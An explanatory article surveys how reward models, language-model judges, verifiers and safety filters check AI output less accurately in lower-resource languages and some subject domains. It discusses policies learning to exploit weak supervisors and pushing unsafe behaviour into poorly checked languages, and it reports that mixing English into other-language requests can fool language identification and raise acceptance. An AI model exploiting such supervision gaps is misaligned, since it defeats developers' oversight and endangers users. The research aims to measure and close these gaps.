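# Uneven supervision of AI models across languages and subject domains

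## How automated supervision works and where it can be uneven

AI language models write text or computer code in reply to a request, and their developers rely on other programs to check the output. These automated checks score answers during training, grade the model before release and block some of its outputs after release. Uneven supervision means that the accuracy of these checks varies across languages and subjects. A check that catches most mistakes in English may miss many in Swahili, and one that works for arithmetic may work badly for medicine. This also affects the model itself, because if a check gives full marks to a wrong answer during training, the model learns to give that kind of answer more often.

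The *policy* is the model being trained. A *supervisor* is any automated check that scores, accepts or blocks the policy's output.

### Why programs check programs

The most obvious reason to automate supervision is volume. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model being trained writes several answers to each request, a supervisor scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Suppose each round uses 500 requests with 16 answers each, for a total of 8,000 answers. A person reading one answer a minute, full time, would get through about 120,000 in a year, enough for fifteen rounds. Training runs often last for hundreds of rounds.

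*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) identifies two limits on human supervision: people cannot keep up with an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) when it acts faster than they can review, and they cannot reliably check work outside their own field. Qualified reviewers are harder to find when the work requires more than one kind of expertise. A Swahili reader or a paediatrician may be easy to find, but checking a Swahili answer about a sick child takes someone who is both.

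Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*. Amodei and colleagues framed it in 2016 as making good use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues framed it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. Proposed methods include debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim before a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, which uses a hierarchy of learned evaluators ultimately based on human judgement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Developers mostly use simpler supervisors, although *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable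 Oversight* (2026) counts some of these, such as AI-generated feedback, as scalable oversight.

A supervisor can be more capable than the policy it supervises in English but less capable in Swahili, so a single ranking of the two is not enough to determine whether the supervision works.

### One request, four supervisors

A mother in Tanzania asks a chatbot in Swahili how to mix a rehydration drink at home for her two-year-old, who has diarrhoea, and when to go to a clinic. The standard recipe is six level teaspoons of sugar and half a level teaspoon of salt in a litre of clean water. The policy writes two answers. Answer A gives the recipe correctly. Answer B is just as fluent but swaps *sukari* (sugar) and *chumvi* (salt), so the drink contains enough salt to kill a small child.

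A **verifier** is a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. For code, it usually runs the policy's program against a set of tests. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final number with a reference answer. In this example, somebody must first write a reference that specifies 6 teaspoons of sugar, 0.5 teaspoon of salt and 1 litre. The verifier then compares the answer with the reference and returns pass or fail. A simple rule that looks for "0.5" will mark Answer A wrong if the policy wrote *nusu kijiko*, half a teaspoon. A language model acting as verifier can handle the wording, but only as well as it handles Swahili. Neither can check the advice about the clinic unless the reference covers it. In training, a pass typically earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0. In evaluation, the share of passes is the policy's accuracy. In deployment, a verifier can hold back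 a software change until the tests succeed.

Many requests have no reference answer, and for these developers often use a **reward model**. It receives the request and one answer and returns a number that stands in for human approval. Its training data consist of preferences: pairs of answers to the same request, with a label for the better one. In the usual method the two scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$, give a probability that a person would choose A:

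$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model until this formula assigns high probability to the labelled choices. If Answer A scores 2.1 and Answer B scores 0.7, the probability that A is preferred is about 80%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a score of 2.1 means nothing on its own. If nearly all the labelled pairs were in English, the scores for Swahili answers depend on what the reward model carries over from English. Training then pushes the policy towards higher-scoring answers, and a deployed system can generate several answers and show the user the highest-scoring one.

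A **judge** is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or to choose the better of two. It needs no special training. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the input may include the instruction, the candidate answer, a reference answer and a rubric (a list of grading criteria), while the output may be a score, a label, a ranking or a written assessment. Some judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, some rate accuracy and tone separately, and some systems combine the verdicts of several judges. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) observe in *M-GATE*, a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, that multilingual systems often keep the framing prompt in English and have only the content in the user's language. So the judge in this example might receive an English rubric and two Swahili answers. Developers use judges mainly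 for evaluation, where they are cheaper and faster than human experts, but a judge's verdict can also serve as a reward or as a preference label for training a reward model. A reward model trained on such labels can inherit the judge's mistakes in Swahili.

A **safety filter** is a classifier that labels a request or response safe or unsafe, often with a category such as self-harm or weapons. In deployment, an unsafe label usually leads to a refusal. In training, developers can use the label to remove examples or penalise the policy. The mother's question is harmless and should pass. Answer B would probably pass too, because a typical filter detects forbidden kinds of content and does not check recipes. Passing the filter is therefore not evidence that the medical advice is right.

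### Counting a supervisor's mistakes

A supervisor can make two kinds of error. The *false-acceptance rate* is the share of bad outputs that it passes, and the *false-rejection rate* is the share of good outputs that it fails or blocks. For example, suppose a verifier checks 120 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, and passes 108 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Its false-rejection rate is 12 out of 120, or 10%, and its false-acceptance rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

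These rates do not give the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which depends on the policy as well. In the example, 20 of the 128 accepted answers are wrong, about 16%. Now let the policy be worse, with 40 correct answers and 160 wrong ones, and keep the verifier's two rates the same. It passes 36 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, so more than half of what it accepts is wrong. A policy that is weak in Swahili can thus make an unchanged supervisor much less useful there. (Multiplying the false-acceptance rate by how often the policy produces bad outputs before training gives its *exposure*, the rate at which bad outputs earn reward.)

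Published papers use the term "false positive" for opposite errors. In work on verifiers, "positive" means that an answer passed as correct, so a false positive is a wrong answer that was accepted. In work on safety filters, "positive" means that the filter raised an alarm, so a false positive is a harmless output that was blocked. Burkert and colleagues follow the safety-filter convention for grammar, where a false positive is a correct sentence that a model flags as faulty. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion.

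A reward model's scores have no natural pass mark, so researchers usually measure its *pairwise accuracy*, the share of answer pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer labelled better. A model that does this in 41 of 50 pairs has a pairwise accuracy of 82%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The figure depends heavily on which pairs are used. Answer A is easy to tell from a page of gibberish, but telling it from Answer B requires knowing which word means salt.

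*Fleiss' kappa* measures something else, the agreement among three or more raters after a correction for chance. The raters may be several judges, or one judge grading translations of the same answer in several languages. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement between pairs of raters and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Let three judges label ten answers acceptable or unacceptable. They are unanimous on seven, calling six acceptable and one unacceptable, and on the other three they split two to one in favour. A unanimous answer counts as full agreement. A split counts as one third, since only one of the three possible pairs of judges agrees. Observed agreement is therefore (7 + 1) / 10 = 0.8. But 24 of the 30 labels are "acceptable", so judges handing out labels at random in those proportions would agree with probability 0.8²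 + 0.2² = 0.68. Kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, much less impressive than 80% agreement sounds. A high kappa would not prove the judges right, either. Judges that all mistake salt for sugar agree perfectly.

### What counts as lower-resource

Reward models, judges and most safety filters learn from data, so they may be weaker in languages with less of it. A *lower-resource language* is a natural or programming language with little text, code or preference data available for training. Researchers often estimate how much text a language has from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Burkert and colleagues combine Common Crawl figures with two ratings of digital and institutional support to sort the languages they study into three tiers.

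| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages, 2026 | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | 1 |
| German | 5.98% | 1 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 1 |
| Czech | 1.15% | 2 |
| Nepali | 0.053% | 2 |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | 3 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.003% | 3 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 3 |

Arabic ranks above Czech despite its smaller share because the leading AI companies have invested in it directly. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but falls in the bottom tier because much of the Philippine web is in English.

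Swahili appears on less than 0.1% of the websites whose language W3Techs could identify (*Usage of Swahili as content language broken down by server-side programming languages*, 2026). Even so, it has more text available than most African languages. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) reports about 1.05 billion Swahili tokens (words or pieces of words) in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text for training. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the collection's non-English documents.

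Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) argue in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* that the term "low-resource" lumps together different shortages. Persian accounts for 0.70% of Common Crawl pages, slightly more than Arabic in the same crawl, and one Persian collection alone holds 72.9 billion tokens. They say Persian lacks labelled data for specialist fields, for non-standard varieties and for preferences. A language can therefore have enough text for a policy to write it fluently but too few preference labels for a reward model to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

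The amount of available code varies similarly across programming languages. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) counted public repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub in July 2025. Python, which they class as high-resource, had 21.5 million. Their low-resource group ranges from R, with 981,000, to Racket, with 22,200. They class MoonBit, a language whose compiler came out in December 2024, as no-resource because it had only 400. Training datasets can be just as uneven. CodeNet, a public set of programs, has 3.2 million samples of Python and 10,800 of Julia, a language for scientific computing, according to *Selective Left-Shift* (2026). New code is also concentrated in a few languages. Nearly 80% of the repositories created in the year to August 2025 used just six, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals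 Some Surprising Developer Trends* (2025).

A "low-resource" programming language can still be popular. *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation for Low-Resource and Domain-Specific Programming Languages* (2024) puts Rust and R in the category and notes that such languages have many developers. Scarce data also affects supervisors differently. A verifier that runs tests does not need to have learned Racket, because the Racket software executes the program, but somebody does need to write good tests.

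### Strata, and two explanations for a gap

How hard it is to check a model's answers also depends on the subject. The final answer to an algebra problem is easy to check in any language that writes numbers in a predictable form, while advice on when to take a child to a clinic is hard to check even in English. It therefore helps to divide a model's use into *strata*, each a combination of language, domain and type of task. For example, medical advice in Swahili and medical advice in English are separate strata.

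An average error rate conceals differences between languages and subject domains. Suppose a test set contains 900 bad answers in English and 100 in Swahili, and a supervisor passes 5% of the English answers and 40% of the Swahili ones. It passes 85 of the 1,000, so its overall false-acceptance rate is 8.5%. That figure does not show that bad Swahili answers get through at eight times the rate of bad English ones.

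In which languages and subject domains are supervisors weaker, and by how much? Do models learn to exploit this weakness, so that training pushes errors or unsafe behaviour into the areas where checking is poor? How can developers measure the gap, including a model's *coverage*, the share of its use in areas where someone has shown that the supervisor's false-acceptance rate is low?

The question about exploitation is the hardest because a model may behave worse in Swahili than in English for two different reasons. *Neglect* means the model behaves poorly in a stratum because little useful training signal reached it. *Displacement* means poor behaviour grows in a weakly supervised stratum because training rewards it there or penalises it elsewhere. For example, a policy might give dangerous medical advice in 12% of its answers in both languages before training, and in 3% of its English answers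 afterwards. If the Swahili rate is still 12%, neglect is enough to explain the gap, but if it has risen to 20%, displacement becomes a serious possibility.

Comparing the two languages in the finished model cannot separate these explanations, since both predict worse results in Swahili. Evidence for displacement has to include measurements of the same stratum before and after training, along with a control run that uses the same data and a supervisor that is accurate in Swahili. Without the control, a rise from 12% to 20% could have another cause, such as the policy losing some of its Swahili during a long period of mostly English training. Neglect can be tested by supplying the missing signal and checking whether behaviour improves.

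The remedies also differ. A neglected stratum needs more useful training signal. But where displacement occurs, more Swahili training with the same supervisor would make the advice worse, because the supervisor would keep rewarding the errors.

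## Reward models in lower-resource natural languages

A reward model starts as a language model that can already read many languages. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then train it on preference pairs. The usual objective is the Bradley-Terry loss, after two statisticians who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

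Here $r_w$ is the score of the preferred answer, $r_l$ is that of the other, and $\sigma$ is the formula given earlier that turns their difference into a probability. Training lowers the average of $L$ over all the pairs.

For the two Swahili rehydration recipes, the earlier scores of 2.1 and 0.7 gave a probability of 0.80, which makes the loss 0.22. A reward model that confuses *sukari* with *chumvi* might instead score them −0.3 and 0.5. The difference is −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The size of the correction is proportional to $1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, which is 0.20 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the correction is about three and a half times as large for the wrongly ordered pair.

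That push only happens if the pair is in the training data, so training on English pairs alone does not correct the confusion between the two Swahili words. Preference data are expensive to collect, so most are in English. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) points out that each new language in principle needs new human judgements, and that developers should ideally collect them again periodically, because a policy trained for long against old labels learns to exploit them.

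A second weakness of the loss is that it depends only on the difference between two scores for the same request, so adding 5 to every score for Ukrainian requests would leave it unchanged. Training therefore does nothing to put Ukrainian and English scores on the same scale, and a developer who sets one pass mark for all languages is assuming that the scales happen to match.

### M-RewardBench

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-REWARDBENCH*, the first broad test of reward models outside English. They started from RewardBench, an English set of 2,985 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They removed items that depend on English spelling, rhyme or grammar, along with some programming items. They translated the remaining items, about 2,869, into 23 languages with Google Translate, and people checked the translations. The items cover ordinary chat, harder chat,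 safety and reasoning.

The tested models date from 2024 or earlier. Reward models that output a score lost more than 8% on average compared with English, and the worst lost more than 13%. The same was true of "implicit" reward models, which are policies trained directly on preference pairs. Their word probabilities can serve as scores. Prompted judges lost only 3% on average.

*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports reward model accuracies on its own translations of RewardBench into four languages. ArmoRM-8B, a strong reward model of that year, scored 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish, 78.9% in Italian, 71.5% in Korean and 69.6% in Chinese, although all of these languages have plenty of text available.

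The per-language results from Gureja and colleagues show where four score-giving reward models were weakest (pairwise accuracy, %):

| Reward model | Spanish | Arabic | Persian | Hindi | Hebrew | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 76.7 | 74.2 | 72.9 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 75.4 | 70.4 | 64.4 | 60.9 | 70.3 | 60.5 |
| Eurus RM 7B | 74.0 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 58.4 |
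| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | 74.8 | 61.9 | 57.7 | 56.3 | 57.2 | 57.1 |

Tülu 2.5 was about 75% accurate in Spanish but not much better than chance in Hindi. Models also differ in which languages they do worst in. URM did worst in Hebrew, whereas BTRM did fairly well in Hebrew but poorly in Greek and Hindi. Gureja and colleagues found that accuracy tends to rise with the amount of data available in a language, but this trend doesn't reliably predict how an individual reward model will perform. Persian has more pages in Common Crawl than Arabic, yet all four models did worse in Persian. This is consistent with the complaint by Mortazavi and colleagues that Persian lacks preference labels more than it lacks text.

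The losses also varied by subject. URM lost 20.8 points on ordinary chat but only 6.6 on reasoning and 3.4 on safety. BTRM lost 10.3 on chat, 4.7 on reasoning and 11.7 on safety. Reasoning scores fell least on average across the ten leading models, perhaps because much of a mathematical solution looks the same in any language.

Accuracy understates how often a model's preferences flip between languages, because new errors can be offset by new correct choices. Gureja and colleagues compared each model's choices in English with its choices on the same items in other languages. They used Cohen's kappa, which is related to the agreement measure described earlier but applies to two raters. No model agreed fully with its own English choices, and most of the flips were on chat items. The accuracies also give a minimum flip rate. If ArmoRM-8B fell from 90.4% in English to 71.5% in Korean, its preference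 must have changed on at least 18.9% of items.

### Bad translation or bad judgement

Part of the measured loss could come from the test itself. If Google Translate garbles the better answer, the reward model is correct to give it a lower score. Three pieces of evidence help estimate the size of this effect.

Gureja and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker translation program, NLLB 3.3B, and accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than with Google Translate. They also showed items to native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish, who agreed with the original labels 80% to 87% of the time at first and 94% to 98% after filtering and refinement. Some of this increase came from correcting labels and from talking to the annotators, who had sometimes preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. A few percent of the labels may therefore still be wrong in translation, in which case even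 a perfect reward model would lose a few points.

URM scored 15.8 points lower in Hebrew than in Spanish. Translation damage plausibly accounts for a few points of that gap, and the rest is a real decline in URM's ability to judge answers. The best evidence is that other models had little trouble with the same translations. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge, scored 84.7% in Spanish and 82.4% in Hebrew, a loss of 2.3 points, so most of what distinguishes the better answer must have survived translation into Hebrew.

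This argument is limited because a strong judge may handle clumsy translation by guessing the original English. Machine translation also tends to produce text that no Hebrew speaker would write, so the result may not hold for natural Hebrew. A better test would use material originally written in Hebrew.

### MM-Eval

*MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models across languages. Its core test has 4,981 items in 18 languages, including Swahili, Basque and Galician, though no single task covers all 18. The chat items come from human conversations in seven languages. For mathematics, a language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem in that problem's language, and each test item pairs a solution that reached the right answer with one that did not. Linguistics items test rhymes, alphabetical order and homophones, using word lists that native speakers reviewed. Another set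 tests whether a reward model detects stray words from another language. Only the safety set relies heavily on machine translation, for both the dangerous requests and the unsafe answers.

The twelve supervisors were seven judges and five reward models, all from 2024 or earlier. Son and colleagues report an average accuracy of 68.9%, though the twelve totals they list average 66.7%. Guessing would give 50%. The five reward models ranged from 64.6% to 76.2%.

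Reward models were 12.8% less accurate in low-resource languages than in English on linguistics, and 18.4% less accurate on safety. Translation is unlikely to explain the safety result. A language model wrote the safe answers directly in each language, so they were more fluent than the machine-translated unsafe ones, and a reward model that favored fluency would have done well. But accuracy differed much more between models than between languages. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B preferred the safe answer 81.7% of the time, while FsfairX, also built on Llama 3, did so only 14.4% of the time, so reward models like FsfairX need fixing in every language.

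Reward models were more accurate on mathematics in low-resource languages. Son and colleagues attribute this to the model that wrote the solutions, whose wrong solutions were persuasive in English but clumsy and easy to spot in languages it knew less well. In any comparison across languages that uses a policy's answers, a reward model can look accurate in Swahili only because the policy's mistakes there are crude. That accuracy may fall as the policy's Swahili improves.

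MM-Eval also has a consistency test in 122 languages. It uses Belebele, a set of reading-comprehension exercises that human translators produced, so machine translation cannot explain the results. The good answer is a normal exercise with a passage, a question and answer choices. The bad answer mixes parts from different exercises and makes no sense. For each language $i$, let $\Delta S_i$ be the average score of the good answers minus the average score of the bad ones. The Language Consistency Index over $N$ languages is

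$$\text{LCI} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta S_i}{\max_j \Delta S_j}$$

If the gap is 4 points in English, 3 in Turkish and 1 in Amharic, dividing each by the largest gives 1, 0.75 and 0.25, and the index is their average, 0.67. The proprietary judges scored near or above 0.8, while open judges and reward models generally did not exceed 0.6.

The low scores arose because reward models rated good exercises lower and nonsensical ones higher as languages became less well resourced, even though Son and colleagues had deliberately made the task easy. In training, a narrower gap between the two ratings means that the policy gains less by writing the good answer, even when the reward model still ranks the pair correctly.

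Some evidence suggests that MM-Eval measures something useful in practice. Five reward models each picked the best of 32 solutions to competition mathematics problems in many languages. Their ranking on MM-Eval predicted their success well ($R^2$ = 0.85), while their rankings on RewardBench and M-RewardBench did not, though five models is a small sample.

The index does not detect when a reward model's scores are all higher in one language by the same amount. If a model gives good and bad answers 4 and 1 in English, but 7 and 4 in Ukrainian, the gaps are equal and the index is a perfect 1. Yet a pass mark of 3.5 would reject the bad English answer and accept the bad Ukrainian one.

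### Scores that run higher in some languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) used four reward models and several judges to score the M-RewardBench items in 23 languages. The reward models gave the same content higher scores in languages with less web text. The rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and its average score was −0.81. Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew scored near the top, and English scored lowest.

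Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work, although Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate. English is the only untranslated language in the set, so translation might explain some of its low position. Translation is less likely to explain why Hindi outscores Italian, since both are translated.

With one pass mark for all languages, set at the median score, the share of answers accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. Acceptance differed by up to 34 points even among languages where pairwise accuracy was above 95%. On safety items, one Skywork model accepted 23% of answers in English, where its pairwise accuracy was 93%, and 67% in Ukrainian, where it was 87%.

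These acceptance rates combine good and bad answers, but they still set a minimum for the false-acceptance rate. Half of the answers in such pairs are the preferred ones, so if the model accepts 67 of 100 Ukrainian answers, at most 50 of those are good. At least 17 of the 50 bad answers then pass, a false-acceptance rate of at least 34%. In English, all 23 accepted answers could be good, but the model would then be rejecting 27 of the 50 good ones. One example is the question of why free speech leads to hate speech. In both languages, the model correctly preferred the answer that challenged the premise, but the worse answer failed in English with a score of −4.51 and passed in Ukrainian with 3.57.

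The obvious remedy is to set a separate pass mark for each language, but this requires a program that identifies the language, which can fail when users mix languages. When Zhou and colleagues put English text around Hindi content, a standard identification tool labelled 44% of the mixed requests as English. The system applied the lower English pass mark to those requests, and acceptance rose from 50% to 75%.

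The cause is only partly clear. Reward models tended to give higher scores to answers to which the underlying language model assigned low probability, but language still predicted the score after the analysis controlled for that probability.

This seems to conflict with MM-Eval, where good answers scored lower in poorly resourced languages. But MM-Eval's consistency test covers 122 languages, while M-RewardBench covers only fairly large ones. In both, the same bad answer tends to score higher in a language with less data.

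### What newer reward models score

Pairwise accuracy has improved a lot since 2024. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, ran a later generation of models on both multilingual tests (accuracy, %):

| Model | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.7 | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual 49B | 89.6 | 89.0 | 76.3 |
| R3 14B, trained on English only | 91.0 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
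| Qwen3 14B, with no reward training | 89.7 | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| mR3 14B | 90.8 | 89.2 | 86.1 |

For recent models, the gap between English and M-RewardBench is 3 points or less. However, these models all write out an assessment before giving a verdict, so they are closer to judges than to the single-number reward models of 2024. Judges had the smaller gap in 2024 too, so part of the improvement comes from a change in the kind of supervisor. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a single-number reward model, also beats the original M-RewardBench results.

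A good score on a translated test is not enough to show that a reward model works well across languages. Nemotron-Multilingual came within a point of its English accuracy on M-RewardBench, but scored nearly 13 points lower on MM-Eval. M-RewardBench also leaves out the languages where problems are most likely. *Lost in Translation* (2026) notes that it includes no low-resource languages, and for that reason added Kazakh to a test of judges that handle images. Similar accuracy in English and Greek is weak evidence of accuracy in Kazakh or Swahili.

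### How far English training carries over

There is good evidence that reward models can be useful in languages absent from their preference data. Wu and colleagues trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in six languages: English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They then used each one to optimize a policy in each of the other languages, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of several outputs. They did the same for dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. The optimized policy generally did better than the starting policy, and in some settings human readers preferred its output more than 70% of the time.

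A reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one from the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a Spanish reward model may have learned to overvalue certain Spanish words, which a Spanish policy can learn to insert. An English reward model's biases would involve English words, which a Spanish policy rarely writes. The direct evidence for this explanation is thin. A simple count of words explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another.

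To compare reward models trained in English with those trained in the target language, Hong and colleagues assembled 86,000 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained one reward model per language on each of two small base models. The English-trained reward model had the higher average accuracy in all four languages. With Llama 3.2 3B as the base, it scored 71.6% on Korean items, compared with 67.3% for the Korean-trained model. They argue that English training disturbs the base model's existing knowledge of other languages the least. English labels also worked for training a policy, raising its win rate in Spanish by 9.3 points as judged by GPT-4o.

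Transfer works, but it leaves a wide gap. The same English-trained reward model scored 90.0% in English, 79.3% in Spanish, 79.0% in Italian and 70.2% in Chinese. On ordinary Chinese chat it scored 54.7%, compared with 68.7% for the Chinese-trained model. The local-language pairs were machine translations of the English ones, so the comparison does not show that English data beat local data in general. People writing and labelling answers in Korean might have produced much better data.

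Transfer can also fail almost completely. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested two open reward models in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four Indian languages with little data. They translated three English preference sets and corrected the translations by hand. Accuracy ranged from 44% to 63% and was mostly close to the 50% expected by chance, so a policy trained in Bodo with such a reward model would get nearly random feedback. For a Bodo request for instructions on hotwiring a car, the reward model scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45) than the safe one (−3.64), although it ordered the same pair correctly in English and Hindi.

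### Training on more languages

The most direct fix is to add the missing languages to the training data. mR3 is a family of reward models with training data in 72 languages. Anugraha and colleagues began with more than 3 million examples from public datasets. GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, wrote three versions of the reasoning and verdict for each example: one with instructions and reasoning in English, one with instructions in the example's language and reasoning in English, and one with both in the example's language. They kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct, dropped those that a smaller model always solved, and selected 100,000 of the rest. They then trained Qwen3 models to reproduce the reasoning and verdicts, starting with the easiest examples.

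Multilingual training helped small models most. The 4-billion-parameter version rose from 84.5% to 87.6% on M-RewardBench, and the 14-billion version from 88.5% to 89.2%. Starting from a stronger base model thus helped about as much as the multilingual training. English instructions and reasoning still gave the best accuracy, though training narrowed the gap with other languages.

The best mR3 model still gets about 14% of MM-Eval pairs wrong. The data selection may also favour easier cases, because it excluded examples on which GPT-OSS-120B failed in the local language. The training data covers 72 languages, but M-RewardBench covers only 23, so accuracy has not been measured for all 72.

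Anugraha and colleagues also used mR3 to train a policy. Its win rate against GPT-4.1-mini rose from 39.1% to 45.2% across 23 languages and from 49.1% to 57.3% in English. The gap between English and the overall figure grew from 10.0 to 12.1 points, but this increase is smaller than the uncertainty in the English figures, which is about 4 points either way. A better multilingual reward model does not automatically make a policy perform more equally across languages.

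### Adding examples to the prompt

RELIC leaves the reward model unchanged and gives it labelled examples before it scores an answer in a target language such as Bodo.

1. Choose better-resourced Indian languages whose text resembles the target language in a numerical representation, and collect answers in them with the label good or bad.
2. For each labelled Bodo answer, find the 25 most similar good examples and the 25 most similar bad ones, and form all 625 good-bad pairs.
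3. Put each pair in front of the Bodo answer and run the reward model. The most useful pair is the one that gives a good answer the highest score, or a bad answer the lowest.
4. Train a retrieval program to rank that pair first. When a new answer arrives, the program selects the examples.

Results for the reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, on safety pairs and on answers to general questions, were as follows (accuracy, %):

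| Language | Safety, alone | Safety, with RELIC | Questions, alone | Questions, with RELIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3 | 64.3 | 51.7 | 57.9 |
| Santali | 43.8 | 67.9 | 45.9 | 60.3 |
| Manipuri | 47.9 | 62.8 | 48.9 | 62.5 |
| Odia | 62.5 | 77.7 | 53.2 | 65.9 |

How the examples are selected matters, since random ones often made no difference or lowered accuracy. The Santali test items were identical in both conditions, so the 24-point rise on safety also shows that the translation preserved usable information that the reward model had failed to use.

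Even with RELIC, the reward model ordered between 58% and 78% of pairs correctly, depending on the test. The method needs some labelled answers in the target language to train the retrieval program, although it does not need matched pairs. Ghosal and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a policy with the improved scores.

### Choosing among answers in several languages

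In mathematics, a model can compensate for weakness in one language by also solving the problem in others. *Best-of-L* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2026) had a policy solve each problem once in each of eight languages, then used an outcome reward model to pick the best solution. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a complete solution is correct, and this one was trained on about 88,000 solutions labeled right or wrong, balanced within each language. On grade-school problems, the approach beat the usual method of picking the best of eight solutions in one language. Accuracy rose from an average of 81.3% to 92.4% with Qwen2.5 7B as the policy, and from 76.2% to 84.0% with Llama 3.1 8B.

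This only works if scores mean the same thing in every language, and Zhou and colleagues found that those of ordinary reward models do not. Training on right-or-wrong labels probably helps, because each label applies to a single solution and so ties the score to a probability of being correct, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the absolute level of the scores.

With Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of eight solutions in different languages was correct for 92.4% of problems, so a perfect selector would have gained another 8 points. Generating eight solutions in English did better than mixing languages once the number of samples was large. The method gives the system a chance to use a solution in a language that both the policy and the reward model handle well, but it does not make the reward model any better at reading Swahili. It also relies on the answer being a number, which needs no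 translation.

### Checklists for open-ended answers

Most requests do not have numerical answers. *Verifying the Subjective* (Sha and Zhu, 2026) breaks the quality of an open-ended answer into a checklist of general reasoning steps and task-specific criteria. A trained model writes a critique that follows the checklist and justifies each point, and the policy's reward combines reasoning quality with whether the answer stays in the right language. The paper tests this method on seven kinds of subjective task in 50 low-resource languages and reports substantial improvements in reasoning and answer quality, especially where conventional reward models do badly.

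A checklist makes mistakes easier to find, because a person can look at the one item that went wrong, but it does not give the model knowledge of the language. "Gives the right amounts of sugar and salt" is a clear criterion, but a model that confuses the Swahili words *sukari* (sugar) and *chumvi* (salt) will mark a dangerous recipe that swaps the two amounts as correct.

*MENLO* collected 6,423 human-annotated preference pairs in 47 language varieties, an average of about 137 per variety. Judge models trained on these pairs improved substantially and could serve as reward models for a policy, but their judgments still differed from the annotators'.

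## Language-model judges in lower-resource natural languages

A judge gets its standard from a prompt rather than learning it from preference pairs, as a reward model does. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) divides that prompt into a role definition, a rubric and an output format. For the rehydration recipe, the role might be "you evaluate medical answers in Swahili". The rubric might cover whether the amounts are safe, and the output might be "correct" or "incorrect", a grade from 1 to 5, or a choice between two answers.

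The language of an answer can change a model judge's verdict in three ways. The judge may misread *chumvi* ("salt") and miss that a Swahili recipe has too much of it. It may notice the mistake but grade more generously in Swahili, giving a 3 where the English version would get a 2. And when it compares a Swahili answer with an English one, it may favour one of the languages regardless of content. A shifted grading scale doesn't affect the result when the judge only has to pick the better of two Swahili answers, but misreading causes errors in every format.

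### Weaker understanding

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges' understanding with 11,478 multiple-choice questions in English and 14 professionally translated versions. The judges chose between the right answer and a wrong one in the same language. They were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some scored close to chance. The amount of web text in each language does not fully explain this order, since the judges did better in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, which have more of it. The gap between English and the other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics.

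Stronger judges lose much less. *Lost in Translation* tested 22 judges that compare two answers to a question about an image, in 25 languages. Most did worst in Kazakh (pairwise accuracy, %):

| Judge | English | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
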